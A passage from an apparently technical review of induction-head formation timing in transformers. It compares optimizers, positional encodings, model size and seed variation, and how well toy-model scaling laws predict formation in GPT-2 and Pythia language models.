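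| Optimizer | Relevant vector | Fitted plateau | Effect of doubling the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Random position, marked | $6.42\,d^{1.44}\,T^{1.07}$ | 2.1 times as long |
| Adam | Random position, marked | $1.45\,d^{1.31}\,T^{0.57}$ | 1.5 times as long |
| Adam | Fixed position, marked | $4.20\,d^{1.22}\,T^{0.29}$ | 1.2 times as long |
| Adam | Fixed position, unmarked | $4.61\,d^{1.21}\,T^{0.30}$ | 1.2 times as long |

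Dividing the first law by the second gives a ratio of about $4.4\,d^{0.13}\,T^{0.50}$. SGD's disadvantage therefore grows with task difficulty, doubling when the context is four times as long.

A rough calculation suggests why timing depends less on context length $T$ with Adam. On the plateau, the useful part of the gradient on the output matrix is proportional to $1/T$. The noise comes from all the vectors together, and because they partly cancel, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt T$. At this stage Adam's rescaling mostly divides by the noise, so the useful part of each step shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $1/T$. The wait should then grow as $T^{0.5}$, close to the measured $T^{0.57}$. This calculation ignores how the attention scores learn, so the agreement may be partly luck.

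The same reasoning applies to batch size. Averaging over $B$ sequences reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt B$, so under Adam the number of updates should fall as $B^{-0.5}$ while noise dominates. In the language models of Aoyama and colleagues, the local exponent was about −0.58 between batch sizes of 16 and 128 sequences. Noise-dominated training with an optimizer like Adam could therefore explain why doubling even a small batch doesn't halve the number of updates.

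These optimizer comparisons don't involve an induction head, but the formation times of Gibson and colleagues' statistical induction heads also differed from theoretical predictions under optimizers other than SGD. A theory based on gradient flow may therefore be right about what delays formation but give the wrong exponent for a model trained with Adam.

In theory, under gradient flow, doubling the learning rate should halve the number of updates before induction heads form, as long as training remains stable. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the loss curves most sharply around its sudden drop, which limits how large a constant learning rate can be. The plateau before the drop is much flatter. With $d=64$ and $T=512$, even the curvature at the end of training is 64 times that at the start (calculated from their formulas). A constant rate low enough to keep training stable through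 the drop may therefore be far lower than the plateau requires, and warm-up lowers the rate further early in training, when larger steps would help.

Neither Olsson and colleagues nor Aoyama and colleagues compared different peak learning rates, so their results don't show how closely the training of real language models follows this rule. Zucchet and colleagues tuned the learning rate in some experiments but did not report how it affected timing.

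### Positional encoding

A transformer represents the order of its tokens with a positional encoding. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) constructs an induction circuit with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. Only the previous-token head, in the first layer, uses relative positions, and only the second layer's head compares the content of tokens. A better positional encoding should therefore mainly make the previous-token head form sooner.

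In the regression experiments, the network learned faster when the relevant vector stayed in the same position. For $d=64$ and $T=256$, the fitted laws give about 3,400 updates with a fixed position and 8,300 with a random one. Marking the relevant vector made almost no difference when its position was fixed, probably because the network learned to use the position first and then ignored the mark.

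A previous-token head has a slightly harder task, because its target is always one place back but at a different absolute position each time. Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with a separate vector for each of 32 positions, and its first layer learned to link every position to the one before it. With relative positions, the layer would only need to learn a single preference for a distance of one, and every position in the context would help to train that preference. This is a reason to expect earlier formation with relative positions, but it isn't experimental evidence. Muşat and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that special positional embeddings could speed up formation by shortening the effective context.

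The positional encoding can also determine which circuit forms. In the alternative mechanism in GPT-2, an earlier head passes on the position of an earlier occurrence of the current token, which requires positions to be stored in the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues' models don't store positions there, so this mechanism can't form in them.

For language models, the smeared-key experiment is the most direct evidence that induction heads form earlier when the previous token is easier to access. The models behind the batch-context law of Aoyama and colleagues allow a much weaker comparison. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, while Pythia uses rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. Both families fit the law reasonably well, so a several-fold difference in formation time between the two encodings would probably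 have been visible, unless other differences between the families cancelled it out.

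## How stable is the timing across random seeds and model sizes?

Most published measurements of when induction heads form in language models come from one training run per setting. They are useful only if the timing would stay roughly the same in a larger model or with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. Neither model size nor seed seems to affect the timing much in language models, although the size comparisons could miss a difference of nearly twofold. In small networks trained on toy tasks, the timing can vary far more from seed to seed.

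### Model size

Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improves abruptly in the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, in models of very different sizes. The in-context learning score also settles at about the same level in all of them. The change developed in the same way when they trained some of their small models on a second dataset.

This comparison is coarse. The window spans a factor of two, as does the gap between successive snapshots of the large models, so two models could form induction heads in the same window at times that differ almost twofold. The full-scale models cover a thousandfold range of parameter counts, so if formation time followed a power of the parameter count, the comparison could miss an exponent between about -0.1 and 0.1.

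In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) followed seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each of eight snapshots, they averaged the prefix-matching scores of the top 2% of heads. In all seven models, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens.

The batch-context law gives about 390 updates for Pythia, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. With so few snapshots, heads that formed at update 400 might first be visible at update 1,000. For the same reason, the agreement between the seven models doesn't rule out moderate differences in timing.

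The number of heads in the top 2% also differs between models, from one of 48 in the smallest to about 20 of 1,024 in the largest. If the first induction head formed sooner in the largest model, an average over 20 heads could hide it.

Before settling on their law, Aoyama and colleagues tested the effect of size more formally by fitting a version with the parameter count $M$ as a third predictor to the same 35 models. The exponent of $M$ was −0.003 ($p=.97$), so the largest model would need only about 1% fewer updates than the smallest. The table gives the result for each measure of formation. Its last two columns convert the exponents into the number of updates a 6.9-billion-parameter model would need relative to a 50-million-parameter one.

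| Measure | Exponent of $M$ | 95% interval | Largest ÷ smallest | Range allowed by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | −0.003 | −0.130 to 0.125 | 0.99 | 0.53 to 1.9 |
| Logit attribution | −0.007 | −0.137 to 0.123 | 0.97 | 0.51 to 1.8 |
| Recall accuracy | −0.015 | −0.188 to 0.157 | 0.93 | 0.40 to 2.2 |
| Mean rank | 0.130 | −0.068 to 0.327 | 1.9 | 0.72 to 5.0 |

When formation is measured by prefix matching, the data are compatible with the largest model forming its induction heads almost twice as early or almost twice as late. When it is measured by mean rank, the best estimate is that the largest model takes nearly twice as long, although the difference is not statistically significant ($p=.19$). Aoyama and colleagues conclude that formation is independent of model size, but it is safer to conclude that size has a much weaker effect than batch size and context length,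 which together changed the number of updates 25-fold in their repeated settings.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Every model above 350 million parameters is a Pythia model, and all six Pythia models share a batch size and context length that no GPT-2 run used. If the law is slightly wrong at that setting, the error could look like an effect of size or cancel a real one. The regression also assumes independent errors, but the errors in the six Pythia dates are probably not independent, because the dates all come from snapshots taken at the same widely spaced steps.

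Comparing the Pythia models only with one another avoids the first problem, because they differ 99-fold in size at a single setting. But even if all six formed their heads between the neighbouring snapshots at updates 256 and 512, the exponent could be as large as 0.15 in either direction.

The learning rate could also hide an effect of model size. Developers usually lower the peak learning rate as models get larger. If Pythia's developers did so, the larger models took smaller steps, which should have delayed their induction heads. If the heads still formed at the same point in training across sizes, larger size would have sped up formation enough to offset that delay.

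The GPT-2 models of Aoyama and colleagues don't have this problem, because all three sizes used the same peak learning rate. They range from 50 to 350 million parameters, but about 39 million of the smallest model's parameters are token vectors. Excluding token vectors, the largest model is about 20 times the size of the smallest (calculated from the vocabulary and layer widths). These models are therefore better evidence on size than the sevenfold range in total parameters suggests, although the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting.

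Aoyama and colleagues' models range from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a factor of 138. That is just over two orders of magnitude, though they describe it as more than three. They acknowledge that current language models are much larger. Another hundredfold increase in size would add uncertainty of about 1.8-fold in either direction, even if the same exponent held.

### Seeds in language models

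To measure variation between seeds, Aoyama and colleagues trained the 50-million-parameter model three times at each of six settings. They report standard deviations in formation time of 0.008 to 0.064, evidently again in base-10 logarithms, or about 2% to 16%. The table compares these standard deviations with the gap between the snapshots just before and after the mean formation time.

| Batch size | Context length | Mean updates | Standard deviation across seeds | Gap between snapshots |
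|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15% | 48% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 16% | 36% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 7% | 19% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 2% | 11% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 5% | 79% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 8% | 23% |

In all six settings, the fitted dates differ across seeds by less than the gap between snapshots. The fitted date can still move within a gap, because a run that leaves the plateau earlier usually has a higher score at the next snapshot. But that score also depends on how fast the heads grow, so the method can't locate the start of the rise very precisely. The 5% figure for a batch size of 128 is the least informative because the snapshots there are by far the furthest apart.

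A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. Pooling the six settings gives a spread of about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 17%, if the true spread is the same in all six. Ordinary variation between seeds therefore seems small. Rare delays are harder to rule out, because having no clear outlier among 18 runs is compatible with up to about 15% of runs forming their heads much later.

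Aoyama and colleagues fitted these six settings alone, once for each of three seeds. The batch exponent averaged −0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.026 across seeds, and the context exponent had a standard deviation of 0.048. In the full fit, the batch exponent was −0.37. The difference of 0.10 is about four times the batch exponent's standard deviation, so this exponent depends more on which settings are included in the fit than on the seed.

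Raising the batch size from 16 to 512 cuts the predicted number of updates 3.6-fold with an exponent of −0.37 and 5.1-fold with an exponent of −0.47. The measured reduction at a context length of 1,024 was about fourfold. For predicting when induction heads form, the form of the law is a bigger concern than variation between seeds.

### Why small networks can vary so much

In Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network, by contrast, the timing varied widely across seeds. They trained about 100 networks at each context length, drawing new items and labels at every update to remove the effect of memorising, and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. The median time grew in proportion to the context length, but the distribution had a long tail of much slower runs. Two-layer networks, with at least 29 seeds per context length, gave a broadly similar distribution.

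Their theory attributes the tail to the initial weights. In their race model, the strength of matching $m$ and the strength of copying $g$ speed each other up. The earlier estimate of the formation time, $2.5N$ for $N$ pairs, assumed that both start at zero. If matching starts at a small value $m_0$ instead, the time becomes

$$t \approx \sqrt{2\pi}\,N\,e^{-m_0}.$$

The exponential arises because copying grows at a rate proportional to $e^m$, and $m$ stays close to $m_0+g^2/2$. The starting value $m_0$ therefore multiplies the growth rate by $e^{m_0}$ throughout the plateau, so a network that starts with a lower $m_0$ doesn't catch up. When $m_0$ is far below zero, the time depends on it even more steeply, growing as $e^{-2m_0}$.

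A network that starts at $m_0=-0.5$ takes about 1.6 times as long as one that starts at zero, and one that starts at $0.5$ takes about 0.6 times as long. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The slowest 5% of runs would then take more than 2.3 times the median, and the fastest 5% would take less than 0.44 times the median. Symmetric differences in the initial weights thus produce a lopsided distribution of formation times. Nguyen and Reddy confirmed this in simulations of the minimal model, where normally distributed starting values were enough to produce a long tail.

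When the network can also memorise, a slow start can prevent an induction head from forming at all. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold number of classes, where memorising and copying are evenly matched. With some seeds, the network learned to copy fairly early, and with others it never did, with few cases in between.

The race model explains why late successes are so rare. A head slightly ahead forms before memorising has shrunk its gradient much, but the gradient for one slightly behind keeps shrinking. The table shows this for 100 pairs at the threshold, assuming as before that memorising reduces the gradient exponentially. Time is in the theory's units, in which the head would form at 251 if it started at zero and the network memorised nothing.

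| Initial matching strength $m_0$ | Formation time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 234 |
| 0.1 | 590 |
| 0.05 | 758 |
| 0 or below | Never forms |

A network forms its head later than 758 only if it starts between 0 and 0.05. With the same illustrative spread as before, about 4% of seeds start in that range, and half never form the head. These numbers are calculated, not measured in the trained networks, but they show how a continuous range of starting values can produce two distinct outcomes.

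Most of this variation seems to come from the attention head. When Nguyen and Reddy trained only the MLP, which memorises, its progress was almost identical across three seeds. The initial values matter even more when every context contains equal numbers of the two labels, because they then determine whether the network moves towards copying at all.

### Why language models might vary less

Differences in method explain some of the contrast. A long tail is easy to miss with three seeds per setting, and Nguyen and Reddy used a threshold of 95% accuracy, so their formation times include variation in how fast the head grows. But the typical spread in language models also seems smaller. The illustrative spread above corresponds to a standard deviation of about 65% in formation time, compared with the roughly 10% that Aoyama and colleagues found.

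Heads may form reliably at ordinary context lengths because language models in these experiments can rarely solve the task by memorising. The GPT-2 models saw each text only once, and new text keeps containing repetitions that they couldn't have stored. This doesn't explain the absence of a long tail, because Nguyen and Reddy saw one even when memorising was impossible.

A language model has many heads that could become induction heads, and the formation date is usually measured from the best one. If eight such heads had independent formation times, the chance that all eight would form later than the median time for a single head would be 1 in 256. A few unlucky initial values would then have little effect on the timing, because another head could form first.

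By the same argument, larger models should form their first induction head somewhat sooner. If each head's formation time varied as in the illustration above, the earliest of 48 independent heads would take about 1.7 times as long to form, on average, as the earliest of 1,024. The evidence on model size is too coarse to rule this out. However, heads in one model share a residual stream and training data, so they are probably far from independent. In Zucchet and colleagues' regression task, adding heads even lengthened the plateau slightly.

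The number of predictions in each update may also affect how much the timing varies across seeds. Nguyen and Reddy used batches of 128 sequences with one scored prediction each. A language model scores a prediction at nearly every position, so even a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens gives more than 16,000 predictions. Many of these involve repeated words, which should make the gradient less noisy. In the seed experiment, the standard deviations were 15% and 16% for the two settings with the fewest tokens per update and 2% to 8% for the other four. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak because the snapshots were coarse and there were few seeds. Larger batches also don't remove differences in the initial weights, which are the source of variation in Nguyen and Reddy's theory.

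All these explanations are hypotheses. Nguyen and Reddy leave open how far their results apply to larger models with many sub-circuits and to more natural tasks. Researchers could test the explanations directly by training about a hundred copies of a small language model with frequent snapshots, then varying the number of heads and the batch size separately. If having more heads makes the timing stable, models with one head per layer should show a long tail of formation times even at large batch sizes.

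### Several heads in one run

Induction heads don't all form together, even within a single training run. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer attention-only language model with two induction heads in its second layer. They report that in-context learning develops at different times in the two heads.

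They tracked the heads with the refined local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It estimates how precisely training has to set a head's weights to keep the loss low. Many small changes to a simple head barely affect the loss, but fewer changes are this harmless in a head that stores a lot of information. The researchers can calculate the coefficient for one head and one kind of text at a time, so it can distinguish heads that look alike in an overall score.

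At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same complexity on the full dataset, but one had clearly higher complexity on computer code. When Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn, different predictions suffered most. The head with higher complexity on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

This specialisation may explain the different timing. If each head learns mainly from one kind of repetition, its formation time could depend on how common and reliable that kind is, rather than on the average for the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that code may have shaped one of the heads, but they didn't vary the amount of code to see whether that head's timing changed.

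The two layers of the circuit also develop at different times. Wang and colleagues divide training into stages, in which the model first learns common word pairs, then learns longer common sequences, then forms previous-token heads, and then forms induction heads. This order supports the idea that previous-token heads have other uses in ordinary text. Those uses could also explain why the order differs from the one in small models where the second layer changes first. At update 8,500, the heads that would become induction heads were also still helping to predict common short sequences.

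In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw many heads reach high prefix-matching scores at about the same time, but with only eight snapshots they could easily have missed a gap like the one between Wang and colleagues' two heads. They also found that some of these heads later lost their high scores as they became function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown by the examples in a prompt. A researcher who picks the strongest induction heads at the end of training and traces them backwards could therefore miss some of the earliest ones.

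The choice of heads affects how stable the timing appears. The highest score in the model rises when the first induction head forms, while an average over the top heads rises more gradually if they form one after another. Aoyama and colleagues used the highest score, so their seed experiment shows that the first head forms at a similar time in each run, but the later heads could vary more.

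## How well do small models predict formation time in language models?

Toy networks are small enough to train hundreds of times, and some are simple enough to solve analytically. If their results carried over to language models, researchers could calculate when induction heads will form in a large model without training it. Context length is the best test of this because its effect has been derived in theory and measured in both a recall task and language models, with apparently opposite results.

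### The same change, opposite signs

The table gives the exponent of context length in each case. A negative exponent means that formation time falls as context length increases. For the two small tasks, the last two columns are calculated assuming a fixed batch size.

| Setting | Source | Updates | Tokens | Scored predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-parameter theory, item-label pairs | Muşat and colleagues | +2 (gradient-flow time) | +3 | +2 |
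| Trained transformer, associative recall | Zucchet and colleagues | +2.25 | +3.25 | +2.25 |
| GPT-2 and Pythia, ordinary text | Aoyama and colleagues | −0.62 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

Context length affects formation time in different directions only when training is measured in updates. When it is measured in scored predictions, a longer context delays formation in all three cases. A recall task scores one prediction per sequence, so a longer context makes the problem harder without giving the network more examples to learn from, whereas a language model predicts every token, so doubling its context also doubles the number of predictions in each update.

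The effects still differ in size. Doubling the context multiplies the number of scored predictions needed by 4.8 in associative recall but only by 1.3 in language models. The choice of measure can't explain this gap, because the exponent in tokens was still far below 2 when Aoyama and colleagues dated formation by mean rank (+0.53) or recall accuracy (+0.20) instead of prefix matching.

The recall law also gets the direction of the context-length effect wrong when applied to the language models. It predicts a 512-fold increase in updates as context length grows from 64 to 1,024, but at a batch size of 16, the language models needed about one-sixth as many updates at the longer length.

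### Three effects of a longer context

Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results reflect different effects of lengthening the context. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and, in natural text, more repeated word pairs. It also makes retrieval harder, because the right token is further away and there are more candidates. They think the first two effects dominate in language models, while the recall task mostly isolates the third.

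This account is sensible, and the reported numbers allow a rough check. If extra tokens help equally whether they come from longer sequences or from more sequences, then the batch exponent of −0.37 measures the benefit of more tokens per update. The remaining −0.25 must then be the net effect of more repetition and harder retrieval.

If harder retrieval contributed +2 to the exponent, as in the theory, repetition would have to contribute −2.25, so each doubling of the context would cut the wait almost fivefold through repetition alone. But in the web text used for training, each doubling between 64 and 2,048 tokens raises the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6. If the wait were inversely proportional to that share, repetition would contribute about −0.57, which leaves about +0.32 for harder retrieval. The +0.32 estimate rests on two crude assumptions,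 but a retrieval contribution anywhere near +2 is hard to reconcile with the data.

Retrieval may matter less in language models because they learn from every position, which mixes short contexts with long ones, as in the theory of Gibson and colleagues. Lengthening the context adds hard cases to the easy ones, whereas in the recall task it replaces easy cases with hard ones.

Aoyama and colleagues' experiment on repeated word pairs casts doubt on the proposed reconciliation, because they concluded that repetition changes how fast the heads grow but not when they start. If that were strictly true, repetition couldn't offset any delay from harder retrieval, and it would be unclear why context length has a larger exponent than batch size. Either repetition does make the heads start forming earlier, which their seven runs were too few to rule out, or a token in a long sequence contributes more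 to their formation than a token in a separate sequence.

### A possible reversal at long contexts

In Aoyama and colleagues' series with a batch size of 128 and context lengths from 64 to 4,096, induction heads formed later again at the longest contexts, even when measured in updates. They tentatively suggest that the benefits of longer contexts for gradient quality and repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder, but they warn that this cause is unproven.

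The paper's statistics support only part of the explanation. In the web text used for training, repetition doesn't level off, at least up to 2,048 tokens. Each doubling of context length from 64 tokens adds about seven percentage points to the frequency of recurring tokens. The gain in reliability grows from about one point between 64 and 128 tokens to about three between 1,024 and 2,048. Reliability does level off in the other three corpora measured, but these runs used none of them. Gradient quality is the more likely cause, since at a context length of 1,024, increasing the batch size beyond 128 sequences barely reduced the number of updates.

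The reversal could also be an artifact. Only the runs with a context length of 1,024 had three seeds, and late in training the snapshots were 100 million tokens apart. That gap is about 380 updates at a context length of 2,048 and 190 at 4,096, while the law predicts formation after roughly 840 and 550 updates. A modest reversal would therefore be hard to distinguish from an error in estimating when the heads formed. The falling learning rate probably contributes little, because its average up to the predicted formation time at 4,096 would still have been over 90% of its peak.

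A clearer result would need contexts well beyond 4,096 tokens, at more than one batch size. If saturated gradients cause the reversal, it should begin at a shorter context length when the batch is larger.

### Exponents change between small models too

Predictions lose precision even before they are extended to language models. Zucchet and colleagues studied the problem of finding a single relevant vector among many, in both a solvable model and real transformers. The table lists their fitted exponents in order from the least to the most realistic network.

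| Network | Training | Context exponent | Dimension exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable model | Gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, one layer, one head | SGD | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Transformer, one layer, one head | Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Transformer, two layers, four heads | Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |

The dimension exponent rises sharply when a transformer replaces the solvable model, before the optimizer changes. The task changes at the same step: the relevant vector now changes position and carries a mark that the network has to learn to use. A transformer also passes each vector through several trainable matrices instead of one, so it has more to learn in every dimension. Switching to Adam mainly lowers the context exponent, and the larger network partly reverses that drop.

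Because of these differences, the solvable model's law predicts poorly at larger dimensions, even if its constant is adjusted to match the two-layer transformer at one setting. For 16 times the dimension, it predicts a plateau 3.9 times as long, but the transformer's own law gives 36 times, so the prediction is off by a factor of about 9. For a context 16 times as long, it is off by a factor of only 1.7.

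When Zucchet and colleagues trained the solvable model with ordinary SGD, random initial weights and batches of 32, all five seeds closely followed the simplified equations. The mismatch with a transformer on a similar task therefore arises because the transformer follows different equations, not because of errors in the solvable model's mathematics.

All four laws in the table have an $R^2$ of at least 0.995. A high $R^2$ means that a power law describes one network over the range tested, but it does not show whether another network will have the same exponents.

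### What carries over

The shape of training carries over from small networks to language models much better than the numbers do. Both go through a plateau followed by a sudden improvement, need repetition in the data before they learn to copy, and learn simpler statistics first. The effects of interventions can carry over too. Making the previous token easier to reach made induction heads form earlier in Olsson and colleagues' language models, as the theory of multiplying parts would suggest.

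In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that the order of events in a toy task correctly predicted the order in a language model. They trained a 2.4-million-parameter transformer on several interleaved series of vectors. In each series, a fixed random rotation turns one vector into the next, and a label marks every point where a series starts or resumes. When a series resumes, the model has to use the label to recall which one it is and predict its next vector.

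The model learned late and suddenly to use a label to predict the first vector of a resumed series. Much earlier, it had learned to predict the later vectors by using the first one to recognise the series. Daniels and colleagues confirmed the difference by giving the model the wrong label, which spoiled its prediction of the first vector but hardly affected the later ones. They then tested training snapshots of the OLMo language model on a translation task given by examples. OLMo also learned to continue the task before it learned to start it correctly.

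This is good evidence that a toy task can reveal separate mechanisms that also develop at different times in a language model. But the toy task gives no way to calculate when either ability will appear in OLMo. Translation also requires more than copying what followed an earlier token, so the result may not be about induction heads.

The same experiment gives some evidence that competing series delay recall. With only one series in the test context, recall began to improve after about 15 million training sequences. With five, it began to improve after about 25 million, or 1.7 times as many, whereas a square law would predict 25 times as many. By 62.5 million sequences, the model's error on the first resumed vector hardly depended on the number of series, even with 19.

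The 1.7-fold delay doesn't estimate the theory's exponent, for two reasons. Daniels and colleagues varied the number of series only in the test, so both dates come from one network trained on a mixture of easy and hard contexts. They always asked for the series shown first, so adding series also increased the distance back to it. Still, a language model also trains on a mixture of easy and hard cases, and the mild delay fits the idea that such a mixture weakens the effect of context length.

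### Why the numbers don't carry over

The theories predict formation in gradient-flow time, whereas language-model training is measured in optimizer steps. The learning rate converts one to the other under plain gradient descent, but Adam has no such fixed conversion, and the learning rate also changes during most language-model runs. Even the constants in the two laws of Zucchet and colleagues, 1.51 for the solvable model and 0.76 for the two-layer transformer, aren't comparable, since one law gives gradient-flow time and the other gives optimizer steps.

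A language model also learns many things at once. In associative recall, every scored prediction rewards copying from the context, but few predictions in web text do. The others add gradient noise that can slow the formation of the induction circuit, although some also help train its previous-token head. We can't determine how these effects balance from a small task that teaches only one skill.

The data differ just as much. Muşat and colleagues describe their setting as a "lexinvariant" language model, in which tokens have no fixed identity from one sequence to the next. In real text, words keep their meanings, and a model can often guess the next one without looking for an earlier occurrence. Reliability is always 1 in the recall task, but in the web text it rises from 0.07 at a context length of 64 to 0.17 at 2,048. Lengthening the context therefore makes copying more useful in the web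 text but not in the recall task.

More realistic data can also widen the gap between a solvable model and the network it represents. In Letey and colleagues' regression task, it widened the gap between linear and softmax attention. Theories of timing that use simplified attention could have the same problem.

Small models are worst at predicting absolute formation times. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 512 pairs, which fill a context of about 1,024 tokens, the recall law predicts that induction heads form after 3.5 billion updates. The language models with that context length and a batch size of 16 formed them after about 3,200. Zucchet and colleagues never proposed this extrapolation, which goes far beyond the settings they tested. But the prediction is about a million times too high, so the law can't predict even roughly when a language model's induction heads will form.

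### Dating a larger language model from a smaller one

A small model trained on ordinary text is a much better guide than a small model trained on a toy task. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted their law to the six repeated settings, all with the 50-million-parameter model, the average result was

$$\ln U = 13.54 - 0.47 \ln B - 0.59 \ln C.$$

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, this gives about 330 updates. The law fitted to all 35 models, including the six Pythia models, gives 390. The equation based only on a two-layer model is within about 20% of one fitted to models up to 138 times as large, even though Pythia processes four times as many tokens per update as any of the six settings.

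Pythia's snapshots at 256 and 512 updates are too far apart to show which number is closer to the actual formation time. Model size also seems to matter little; if it mattered more, the small model would have predicted the wrong time. I made this calculation after the fact, from published averages. A proper test would be to publish the predicted formation time before a larger run starts, then save snapshots every few dozen updates around that time.

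Zucchet and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues (2024), who used the performance of fine-tuned models to predict whether an ability would emerge in larger ones. Snell's group studied how capable a model must be, not how long it must train.

### An experiment to separate the effects

Aoyama and colleagues leave the balance between the three effects of context length to future work. An experiment to isolate the effect of retrieval difficulty would have to vary distance and the number of competitors while keeping tokens per update, frequency and reliability fixed.

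Artificial text would let an experimenter vary attention span and the distance between repeated tokens separately. Suppose every sequence has 1,024 tokens, and each token appears at most twice, no more than 60 places apart. Attention could reach back 64 tokens in one model and 1,024 in another. Both models would train on the same text, but an untrained head in the second would spread its attention over up to 16 times as many tokens. In a further series of runs, attention would always reach back 1,024 tokens and only the distance between repetitions would change.

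If formation time grew with the square of the number of competitors, the wider attention would delay formation by a factor of up to 256. With the exponent of 0.32 estimated above, the factor would be about 2.4. This difference is large enough to detect even with widely spaced snapshots. Repeating the runs with the loss measured only at the end of each sequence would then show how much of the difference between recall tasks and language models comes from learning at every position.

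The experiment could also use natural text, but with less control. The experimenter could join sixteen 64-token passages from different documents into one sequence and either allow or block attention between passages. Tokens per update and the repetition within each passage would stay the same. But common words would also recur across passages, usually with different continuations, so allowing attention between passages would raise the frequency of repetition and probably lower its reliability. The experimenter would therefore have to measure the size of the retrieval effect in artificial text first, and could then check whether it is similar in natural text.
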